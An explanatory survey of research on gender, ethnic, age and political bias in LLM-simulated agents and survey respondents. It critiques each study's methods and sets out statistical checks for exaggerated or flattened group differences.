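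An agent's own choices and its treatment of other people should be judged by different standards. A simulated woman should choose as real women do, but how an agent should treat others depends on what the model is used for. A model that screens real job applicants should treat equally qualified men and women alike, while a simulated employer in a study of discrimination should discriminate about as much as real employers do.

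An experiment can separate the effect of an agent's own attributes from the effect of the other player's by varying the two independently. Corazzini and colleagues did this with gender in their ultimatum games and found that offers to women varied slightly more between repetitions than offers to men.

### Stated and enacted bias

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared models' answers about groups with the behavior of simulated members of those groups. Their agents faced four decisions: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about an opposing candidate, and train as an astronaut or a plumber. Each agent had a stated gender, ethnicity or political ideology, which gives 12 combinations of attribute type and decision. For every attribute, the model wrote 100 personas and then made the decision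 as each of them. The paper measures enacted bias as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. If 90% of women, 80% of non-binary people and 60% of men evacuate, the gap is 0.30.

To measure stated bias, Li and colleagues told the model that someone had taken an action, such as evacuating, and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as one of the options.

| Model | Stated bias, average gap | Significant cases | Enacted bias, average gap | Significant cases |
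|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.808 | 12 of 12 | 0.069 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.741 | 9 of 12 | 0.549 | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.000 | 0 of 12 | 0.513 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 1 of 12 | 0.549 | 11 of 12 |

Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, the other two models, resembled GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that as models advanced, stated bias fell and enacted bias rose. But enacted bias rose only between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, after which the average gap stayed about the same. Most of GPT-3's agents also reacted the same way whatever their persona, so its gap was probably small because the model made little use of the persona.

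The stated and enacted gaps use different scales. A model that estimated that 51% of evacuees were women could correctly name a woman as most likely every time and get a stated gap of 1, while a model that always answered "unknown" would get 0. GPT-4o's average of 0.083 would result from one gap of 1 and eleven gaps of 0, and in the protest scenario it did name a liberal all 500 times. The fall in stated bias may therefore mostly reflect later models having learned to answer "unknown".

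Although GPT-4o declined to link protest with ethnicity when asked, its agents almost always acted on that link. Of its 100 Asian agents, 99 followed the advice to stay away from the protest, while none of the Black or Native American agents did. Also, 198 of its 200 conservative agents chose to be plumbers.

Much of this came from how Li and colleagues produced the personas. For the flood scenario, they told the model to describe how likely the person would be to evacuate, so any association with the person's group could enter the description before the agent decided anything. When they left that instruction out, or used only a name and a label, GPT-4o's agents showed no significant gender or ethnic gap in the flood scenario. Horton and colleagues had found that models follow a stated preference almost perfectly, so having the model write down what a woman would do can turn a weak association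 into a rule that the agent follows.

Li and colleagues also searched for studies of real people and found six group differences that several studies supported. GPT-4o's agents differed in the same direction as real people on all six, which would happen by chance 1 time in 64. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search could not reveal differences the model had invented, because it covered only differences that researchers had found in people.

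Newer models still act out group differences. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.4 with everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The study paired each of 268 activities with gender, ethnicity and ideology, making 804 pairings, and kept 506 decisions on which the groups differed significantly. Because the study deliberately searched for differences, this number does not show how common they are. If a decision produced no difference, GPT-5.4 could write a replacement, up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, up to 19% of the pairings, or about 150, could have passed by chance.

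A pattern across unrelated decisions is better evidence of a learned association than a single decision. In 20 decisions between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander agents chose the formal channel 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian agents. They chose it less often in 15 of the 20 decisions (p = 0.041), but the study coded five kinds of choice, so a difference like this in one of them could be due to chance.

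Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved a review. Female agents had been more likely than male agents to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another found it realistic, so plausibility is evidently a poor test of whether a difference is a stereotype.

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) found a more consistent difference in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They told four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender and react to news headlines. Black personas reacted more negatively than white ones in 82 of 84 significant comparisons, and the difference persisted on headlines unrelated to race. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but without real people's reactions to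 the same headlines, we can't tell how much of it is error.

### Electing a leader

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, measured both how agents with an attribute behave and how others treat them. They put 748 people into groups of four, each with two men, to discuss a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. Members rated their own willingness to lead, the two with the highest ratings became candidates, and the group elected one of them. The leader's score on a task determined the group's reward. Men and non-men did equally well on that task.

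Members of some groups saw each other's names, avatars and pronouns, while members of other groups saw only aliases such as "Bear". Qian and colleagues then built an agent for each person, with the same demographic details, and gave it the transcript of the human discussion. For the groups with aliases, they also tried agents without any persona. The table gives the percentage of groups that elected a man.

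| | Identities visible | Identities hidden | Hidden, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 55 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 59 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57 | 73 | 52 |

Qian and colleagues describe Gemini and GPT as mirrors of human bias and Claude as a mask. When identities were visible, Gemini's groups elected the same person as the human group 46% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. They also passed over their best member about as often as human groups did, and the leaders they elected fell short of that member by a similar margin. Human groups elected leaders who scored 14.5% below their best member, while the leaders elected by Claude's groups scored only 2% below.

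The labels fit Gemini best. GPT matched individual human choices more often than chance, but its groups elected men exactly half the time, so it did not reproduce the overall preference for men. Claude's agents may have chosen well partly because they were so alike. A man and a non-man tied for the best score in 93% of Claude's groups, compared with 36% of human groups, so Claude's agents had fewer ways to choose badly.

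Claude's agents elected men more often when identities were hidden than when they were shown. The agents still knew their own gender, and the men volunteered as candidates more often. Going by the published shares, all the candidates were men in about 25% of the groups, and none were in about 2%. If men had won half of the remaining 73%, they would have won 62% of the elections overall. Self-nomination accounts for about half of men's excess over 50%, and voting accounts for the rest. Qian and colleagues suggest that the voters, who could not see anyone's gender, responded to confident language in the transcripts, which is more common among men.

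The same calculation gives a different result for people with visible identities. Self-nomination explains only about one point of their 15-point excess, and the votes explain nearly all of it. One group of voters can elect mostly men because men put themselves forward, while another does so because its members prefer men to equally willing women.

Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude corrects for bias when identities are visible and stops when they are hidden. The rise from 57% to 73% is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the fall among people from 65% to 55%, so the experiment is weaker evidence that hiding identities helped the human groups.

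### Gender labels and names in a game of deception

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill the others at night, and everyone votes by day on whom to eliminate. A Guard protects one player each night, and a Seer learns one player's role. In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the Chinese model GLM-3 play all seven parts in 96 games. They varied the agent's own gender and the other players' genders separately.

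When Zhang and colleagues reversed the other players' genders, the Guard chose the same player to protect only 35% of the time, and the Seer chose the same player to investigate 64% of the time. Removing the agent's own gender changed more than half of the decisions for most roles. The researchers then replaced the labels "male" and "female" with seven first names, such as Scott and Judith. Adding or removing these names also changed more than half of the votes. They conclude that the model discriminates even when only a name conveys gender.

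This method counts any changed decision as an effect of gender. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison in which the model received the same prompt twice, so we don't know how often its decisions change by chance. A player who picked a target at random from six others would change targets five times in six, regardless of gender. The experiment with names has a further problem, because results also differed between names of the same gender. For example, Kenneth was the most persuasive name for a Guard who led the discussion, while male and female names overall differed very little in persuasiveness.

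Werewolves killed women more often than men, and Guards protected men more often than women. One agent said it chose its victim because she "is a female and is not my teammate". Women still won more often than men as Werewolf, Guard or Seer. A test of names would be stronger if it compared Scott with Timothy as well as with Judith, because comparing two male names would show how much a change of name matters when gender stays the same.

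### Test scores, grades and pay

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave the same personas to four models in three tasks. In the first task, the models answered multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects under instructions such as "You are a female." Only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were significant, fewer than the 36 that chance might produce at the 5% level.

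In the second task, the user stated a gender and asked whether an answer was correct. Wherever there was a significant difference, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. In the third task, the user asked what starting salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, where chance would produce about 20, and the model often suggested lower salaries to women. Combining attributes widened the gap. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests, although Sorokovikova and colleagues had chosen these two personas because they combined the attributes with the highest and lowest average salaries.

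One reason for the contrast is that a test question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the persona. Suppose an attribute always raises the log odds of an answer by 0.4. If the model would otherwise give that answer with 99.3% probability, the shift raises this to 99.5%, a difference too small to detect with a hundred questions. If the probability starts at 50%, the same shift raises it to 60%. A one-line request for salary advice doesn't determine the figure, so the model has to rely on associations from its training text, which contains plenty about who earns what. A salary in dollars can also reveal small shifts that a choice between A, B, C and D would hide.

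The tasks also differed in that the model played a woman in the test but dealt with one in the other two tasks. The contrast between test scores and pay is therefore partly a contrast between having an attribute and meeting someone who has it. Each task had only one wording, so the significance tests don't account for how results would vary with the wording.

Pay advice does not always differ by gender. *When AI Sets Wages*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, had eight models set hourly rates for 60,000 real freelancer profiles, changing one attribute at a time. Switching between a man's and a woman's first name made no significant difference in any model. An instruction to take gender into account had no effect on GPT-4o, though it did comply when told that one gender charged much more. Detailed profiles leave less room for associations than a one-line description does, and a first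 name is a weaker cue than a stated gender. Results also differ between models. In Sorokovikova and colleagues' salary task, Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a significant gender difference for four of ten jobs and GPT-4o mini for only one.

Location and age had large effects on the hourly rates GPT-4o recommended for freelancers. It recommended an average of $19.07 for freelancers from the Philippines, and $39.40 when Cohen and colleagues changed the country to the United States. A strongly worded instruction to ignore location cut this gap from 107% to 25%. GPT-4o also recommended 46% more for freelancers aged 60 than for those aged 22 ($36.80 against $25.21), and a similar instruction to ignore age reduced the gap only to 43%.

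Cohen and colleagues take the fact that the age gap persisted as a sign that the bias is deeply embedded. But they had removed every reference to work experience from these profiles, so age was the best remaining clue to experience. A client might well pay more for a designer with 35 years of practice. Giving both freelancers the same stated experience would show how much of the gap is due to age itself.

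Lending prompts also leave much to the model's judgement. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while human participants showed weaker and less consistent preferences.

### Overcorrection

Developers train models not to discriminate, and this training may overcorrect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models decide whether to invite job applicants to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with American employers. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up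 to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

Gao and colleagues think that later training first reversed the bias and then brought it close to zero. But their only model from 2023 was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the starting point could be peculiar to that model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar direction in six recent models, where all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 ethnic biases favoured the minority. It offers overcorrection as a hypothesis and notes that a clean test would compare a base model with its tuned version.

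In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. The table shows how much more or less often tuned models selected candidates from each group than otherwise identical candidates, alongside results from experiments with human employers.

| Candidate | Human employers | Tuned models |
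|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | +4% | +13% |
| Black, compared with white | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −41% | −6% |

Tuning increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. In the tuning data of one open model, Olmo-3, material advocating equal treatment mentioned disability much less often than gender or race, which may explain why tuning did not help disabled candidates.

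These results only partly support overcorrection. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so tuning enlarged their preferences rather than reversing them. Tuning also increased the weight the models gave to every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The base models had hardly responded to the applications, so some of the growth in the demographic effects must come from models learning to do the task. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained a little weight and disability lost some.

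A model can show a gap of zero and still have a learned association with a group. Suppose a model has learned an association that lowers women's chances by eight points, and later training adds eight points whenever the prompt resembles a test of fairness. The gap would be zero in such a test, but eight points in a prompt that did not trigger the correction. GPT-4-turbo fits this description in Li and colleagues' experiment, with no stated bias but an average enacted gap of 0.513.

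In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested 14 models on 100 moral dilemmas. They either stated the race and gender of the person concerned or had the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, the models decided against that person 4.4 percentage points more often, even when they had solved it correctly. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that explicit labels trigger fairness that the models otherwise lack. However, decisions also became less favourable to white people and men, so part of the change may come from the puzzle itself. Repeating the test with a puzzle about an irrelevant attribute, such as the person's house number, would measure that part.

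Researchers who simulate discrimination face the opposite danger from those who audit hiring software, because their models may fail to reproduce real employers' bias. If they used tuned models like Wang and colleagues' to stand in for American employers, the simulated employers would favour Black applicants by 9%, whereas real employers respond to them 32% less often. A policy against racial discrimination would then seem unnecessary.

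## Checking simulated group differences against real people

Checking only the population average can miss errors in the differences between groups. Suppose that 60% of real women and 50% of real men accept an offer, so 55% of a population with equal numbers of both accept. A simulation in which 80% of women and 30% of men accept has the same average, but it makes the difference five times too large. A simulation in which 45% of women and 65% of men accept also has the same average, but it reverses the difference.

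*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recounts a 2024 comparison of synthetic answers with a real survey. The synthetic answers came close to the survey's averages but varied less. The relationships between answers and respondents' characteristics also often differed from those in the real data, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

A check of group differences should therefore compare:

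- the mean answer of each group
- the gap between the groups, including its sign
- the spread of answers within each group
- the share of all the variation that the attribute explains

Statisticians write the last of these as

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups}+\text{variance within groups}}$$

This measure is 0 if all groups have the same mean, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. With yes-or-no answers, a group's mean determines its spread, so comparing spreads adds information only when questions have more than two answer options.

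### Language models against a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with two large surveys. The General Social Survey supplied 10 questions and data on 14,704 Americans interviewed between 2016 and 2024. The World Values Survey supplied 16 questions and data on 91,774 people in 63 countries. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models received the profiles of about 100 real respondents. The models either answered as each person or estimated how likely that person was to choose each option.

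Chen and colleagues compared the models' individual answers with a lookup table, which predicts that each person will answer as most people with similar demographics do. They built the table from half of the real respondents and tested it on the other half. It got 58.9% of the American answers right, the same as the best language model, while a simple regression got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, while the models, answering as individuals, got 17% to 25%. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports a similar result for a survey of Lithuanian employees, where a purely statistical method fitted to other respondents did as well as the best of 37 language models.

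The lookup table has an advantage because it contains many real answers to the same question. But researchers can build it only if they already have those answers, in which case they hardly need a simulation.

The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers. When Sonnet estimated probabilities for the American questions, its distribution was nearly identical to the real one, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.017 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When it answered as individuals, the divergence was 0.082. But the estimates that matched the population so well exaggerated group differences at least as much as the individual answers did. Chen and colleagues measured this with a *stereotyping index*:

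$$\Delta\eta^2=\eta^2_{\text{model}}-\eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

A positive index indicates *over-determination*, meaning that the attribute predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's. On the American questions, Sonnet's median index was 0.081 when it answered as individuals and 0.104 when it estimated probabilities. More capable models did not generally do better, and Sonnet's index was higher than the smaller Haiku's.

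Confidence in banks is the most striking example. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers, but in the most extreme case they explained about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. On whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

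These examples do not cover sex, race or age. Chen and colleagues include sex and race among their groupings for the American survey, and sex and age for the international one, but they report only medians over all combinations of question and grouping. The index could be large for politics and still be near zero for sex.

Even the medians are hard to interpret, because the human shares come from the full surveys and the models' shares from about 100 simulated people per question. In a small sample, groups differ by chance, which pushes $\eta^2$ up. If an attribute with $k$ groups has no effect at all, the average $\eta^2$ among $n$ people is

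$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

With seven political categories and 100 people, chance alone would produce an $\eta^2$ of about 0.06. The median indexes for the American questions were 0.03 to 0.08 when the models answered as individuals, so chance could account for much of them. If the respondents to the international survey were spread over all 63 countries, the $\eta^2$ from chance would be above 0.6. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this. Calculating the human share from the same 100 people would remove most of the problem. The result for banks is far too large to come from small samples.

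### Picking the wrong segment

Companies often use simulated people to decide which part of the population to target. Chen and colleagues tested how over-determination would affect this decision. For each question and grouping, they found the segments with the highest and lowest shares of people at the top end of the answer scale, separately for real and simulated people.

When Sonnet answered as individuals, its median gap between these segments was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. It ranked the wrong segment highest in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, the simulated segments differed by at least 25 percentage points, while the real ones differed by at most 10. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government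 or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the simulated people differed by 74.

Whether choosing the wrong segment half of the time is a poor result depends on how often guessing would be wrong. Guessing would be wrong half of the time between two sexes and six times out of seven among seven political categories. Without separate results for each grouping, it isn't clear how much better than guessing the model was. Choosing the wrong segment also matters little when the real segments hardly differ.

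Small samples also inflate the gaps. Splitting 100 simulated people equally among seven groups leaves about 14 per group. Even if every simulated person had a 50% chance of giving the high answer, the top and bottom groups would differ by about 36 points on average. Some of the apparently hallucinated splits may therefore be sampling noise. The 74-point gap is more reliable, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 86.

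### A simulated counterpart for each respondent

*Answering the persona, not the person*, by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, avoids this mismatch by giving every real person a simulated counterpart. The study used 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona contained 31 facts about one respondent: their country, nine details such as age, gender, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much they cared about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

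Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, always testing it on people it had not been fitted to. They did this separately for the real and simulated answers. Simulated answers often vary less than real ones, so a large share of their variation may still be a small amount. To put everything on one scale, they multiplied the explained share, $R^2$, by the relative size of the variation:

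$$\text{explained variance}=R^2\times\frac{\text{variance of simulated answers}}{\text{variance of real answers}}$$

The table gives the averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of real people's answers set to 1.

| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

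Two real people with the same 31 characteristics often disagree, because they have had different lives and because surveys measure opinions imperfectly. Simulated people with the same characteristics disagree much less. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from nutrition, where a model that receives only demographics cannot distinguish a 67-year-old white woman who eats 800 kilocalories from one who eats 2,200.

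Running the prompts again doesn't restore these differences. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 personas. Variation between runs was 0.098 on the scale in the table, or 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained in people. This variation also doesn't persist as differences between real people do. A simulated person's departure from the typical answer tends to disappear in the next run, whereas someone who distrusts strangers will usually still distrust them next week.

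As a result, the simulated answers correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they were meant to represent (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). The regression, which had learned from other people's answers, reached 0.44 with the same 31 facts.

Over-determination varied a lot between questions. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced more variation in both models (1.22) than all the variation among real people. On interest in politics, it produced less variation in Gemini (0.100) and GPT-5-mini (0.054) than in people (0.208). Both models made nearly everyone interested, with about 80% of Gemini's simulated people and 89% of GPT-5-mini's "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents.

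For each question, Suchecki and Florès deleted from the prompt the three facts about the simulated person that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance explained by the persona fell by about half, but the answers became less diverse, with the most common answer rising from 45% to 55% of all answers.

### Age, gender and ethnicity

Most of the over-determination in GPT-5-mini came from personal values, not demographics. The table breaks down the explained variance by type of information.

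| | Country | Nine personal details | 21 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.221 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.351 |

The nine personal details had only slightly more influence on GPT-5-mini's answers than on real people's, but nearly four times as much on Gemini's. Both models relied heavily on values worded similarly to the question. In GPT-5-mini's answers, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in views on reducing income differences, compared with 14% in real people's answers.

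Both models underestimated how much gender predicts interest in politics and overestimated how much age predicts religiousness. In real people, gender was the third-best predictor of interest in politics, with a contribution of 0.022. It was not among the top three predictors in either model, so it contributed at most 0.007 in Gemini and 0.004 in GPT-5-mini. Age was the third-best predictor of how religious the simulated people were, contributing 0.063 in Gemini and 0.047 in GPT-5-mini. These figures are at least about four times its contribution in real people, which was no more than about 0.012. The personas did not include ethnicity.

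*Plausible but Not Valid* found little exaggeration when it changed one field at a time. Changing a simulated employee's gender moved the answers by 0.06 of a human standard deviation on average. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved them by 0.49, while real employees in these roles differed by 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, while the difference between real employees was 0.44.

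The two figures in each pair measure slightly different things, because real managers also differ from other employees in age and education, whereas the simulated ones differed only in role. The right comparison for an effect from paired prompts is therefore a human difference adjusted for the other facts in the profile. The human sample was also small, with 263 employees, only about 63 of them men. A typical comparison within that sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations, so it can't show whether a gender effect of 0.06 is right.

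Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) provide encouraging evidence on race in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county, along with each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in the following year's survey. They registered the predictions before that survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

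When the questions were ranked by the difference between Black and white residents' answers, the predicted and real rankings had a correlation of 0.68. Rankings from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.87, which is roughly the best any prediction could achieve. GPT-4.1 was therefore quite good at identifying which questions the groups differed on and the direction of the difference. But a ranking ignores the size of the differences, so a simulation that tripled all of them would score just as well. The model also got some questions clearly wrong. For example, it predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than white residents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but they kept them open slightly longer, by 0.11.

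### How groups can be both exaggerated and flattened

Critics say that models exaggerate the differences between groups of simulated people but show too little variety within each group, a problem called *flattening*. Pew Research Center reports both problems in AI estimates, which tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement in public opinion.

Both can be true because they concern different parts of the variance. Suppose women and men rate their trust in other people from 0 to 10. Real women average 5.5 and real men 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. For two groups of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the gap, here $0.25^2=0.0625$. The variance within them is $2^2=4$. Gender therefore explains $0.0625/4.0625$, or 1.5%, of the variance. The table shows what happens when a simulation doubles the gap, halves the standard deviation, or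 does both.

| | Gap | Standard deviation within groups | Variance between | Variance within | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0625 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Gap doubled | 1.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 5.9% |
| Spread halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 | 5.9% |
| Both | 1.0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, the gap is twice as wide as in reality, although the total variance has fallen from 4.06 to 1.25. The simulated women and men are too different from each other, and each group is too uniform.

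Doubling the gap between groups has exactly the same effect on the share of variation explained as halving the spread within them. Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the opposite of flattening, but their index would also be positive if a simulation got the gap right and only made each group too uniform. Reporting the gap and the spread separately would show which error occurred. On interest in politics, the persona explained a larger share of the variation in Gemini's answers than in people's (44% against 21%), but the amount of variation it explained was only half as large.

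In general, if a simulation multiplies the gap by $g$ and the standard deviation within groups by $s$, the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^2$$

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measured both errors for Democrats and Republicans in three American surveys. The gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide in the simulated data as among real people, and the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times as large. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

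The most extreme model was also the most advanced, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, with a gap 2.23 times as wide as the real one and a spread 0.41 times the real one. By the formula, this multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variation by about 30. If we assume that party explains 10% of the variation among real people, that ratio rises from 1 to 9 to 30 to 9, so party would explain 77% of the variation in the simulation. This is 7.7 times the real share, close to the 7.6-fold increase the study measured. GPT-6.1-Sol, unlike the other models, answered all the questions for a persona in one call, which may have made its simulated people more consistent partisans.

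Raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid stereotypes can widen the spread of answers, but it mostly makes each simulated person less consistent. In one model, Qwen, agreement between two rounds of answers after such changes was 33% to 59% of the level among real people questioned twice, ten days apart. Researchers checking the spread should therefore collect a second round of answers, to separate lasting differences between simulated people from random changes.

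### Noise in the human data

Human data are noisy too. People misread questions, answer carelessly and change their minds, which widens the spread within groups and lowers the share that any attribute explains. This could make a simulation look over-determined when it isn't. It would not make the simulated gap look too wide, because random mistakes leave the average difference between groups unchanged. (Systematic misreporting is different. If men overstate their tolerance for risk and women do not, the human gap is itself wrong.)

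Suchecki and Florès calculated how much noise in people's answers would explain why the persona accounts for less of the variance among people than in GPT-5-mini. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in people's answers that is not noise. Dividing the share the persona explains by reliability gives the share it would explain if answers were measured perfectly. If reliability is 0.7, the persona explains 27% of the variance among people, compared with 19% before the correction. In GPT-5-mini, it explains 88% after a similar correction for differences between runs. For the two corrected shares to be equal on a typical question, human reliability would have to be about 0.22, meaning that 78% of the variance in people's answers was noise. That much noise is implausible because people mostly give the same answer when a survey repeats a question.

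Sampling error is a more serious problem for group gaps, because a survey of a few hundred people may find a difference that is several points too large or too small. The error in a simulated group difference, $E$, combines the uncertainty of both sources:

$$SE(E)=\sqrt{SE_{\text{simulated}}^2+SE_{\text{human}}^2}$$

In the ultimatum game example, simulated women accepted offers 20 percentage points more often than simulated men, while real women accepted them 5 points more often than real men. The simulation's error was therefore 15 points. With ten wordings and a hundred runs of each, the simulated difference had a standard error of 2.7 points in the earlier example. For a human experiment with 500 women and 500 men, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. The combined standard error is 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's error extends about 8 points either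 way. Chance is very unlikely to explain an error of 15 points, but it could easily explain one of 5 points.

Comparing two samples of real people shows how well a perfect simulation could do. In the Baltimore survey, GPT-4.1's ranking of the questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals had a correlation of 0.08 with the real ranking. But two halves of the real sample reached only 0.35, so even a perfect simulation would have scored low. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed on local matters such as shops and travel. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, by contrast, the share of variation in answers that party explained differed by at most 20% between two human samples, so sampling can't explain an increase of 2.5 to 7.6 times in the simulated answers.

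### When no human benchmark exists

Researchers often want a simulation because nobody has asked real people the question, so good results on familiar questions are a weak guide to how well it will work. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, their finding fits Boelaert and colleagues' observation that errors change from topic to topic, so a model that gets the gender gap right on trust may get it wrong on lotteries.

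The best solution is to collect some human data, and a modest sample is often enough to show that a simulation greatly exaggerates a group difference. Suppose about half of all players accept the offer, and the simulated gap between women and men is precisely known to be 20 percentage points. If the real gap is 5 points, a sample of about 175 women and 175 men gives an 80% chance of showing that the simulated gap is wrong. Having the same chance of showing that the real gap is not zero would require nearly 1,600 women and as many men.

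If a human study is already planned, the researcher can register the simulated results before it starts, as Bafna and colleagues did. In July 2026, before the survey went out, they fixed the model, the prompts, the predicted group differences and the threshold for success, which kept them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. For a study of age or gender, the registered prediction should include the size of each gap and the spread within each group as well as the ranking.

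Without human data for a question, the researcher can't calculate $E$, but related surveys can still reveal a likely problem. In the European data, all 31 facts together explained at most 27% of the variation in people's answers to any of the 15 questions. If age and gender alone explain 60% of the variation in simulated answers to a similar new question, over-determination is the likely reason. A low share is less informative, because a simulation can have a realistic share and still get the direction of the gap wrong.

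## Testing whether an effect comes from the training data

Comparing a simulation with real people can show that a group difference is wrong, but not where the error came from. Some tests for the source only require asking the model more questions, while others require earlier versions of the model, its internal states or the training text, which few developers release.

### Asking the model what it knows

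The easiest test is to ask the model how a group would answer a question, and also to have it answer as a simulated member of that group. If the direct estimate is right but the role-played answer is wrong, the model has the information but does not use it when playing a person.

In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Yuliya Li, Achim Rettinger and Dominik Beyer made this comparison with data from the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey. Each of the 1,720 respondents had a loneliness score from 3 to 9, based on how often they said they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. In all four countries studied, adults aged 18 to 34 were about a point lonelier than those aged 65 or older. This contradicts the stereotype that loneliness is mainly a problem of old age.

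Three models answered the same questions in the role of a person from a given country and age group. In separate calls, they estimated how scores in that group were distributed. The table shows the older group's mean minus the younger group's, so a negative figure means younger adults are lonelier.

| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
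| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimated | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| Mistral Small 4, simulated | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimated | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
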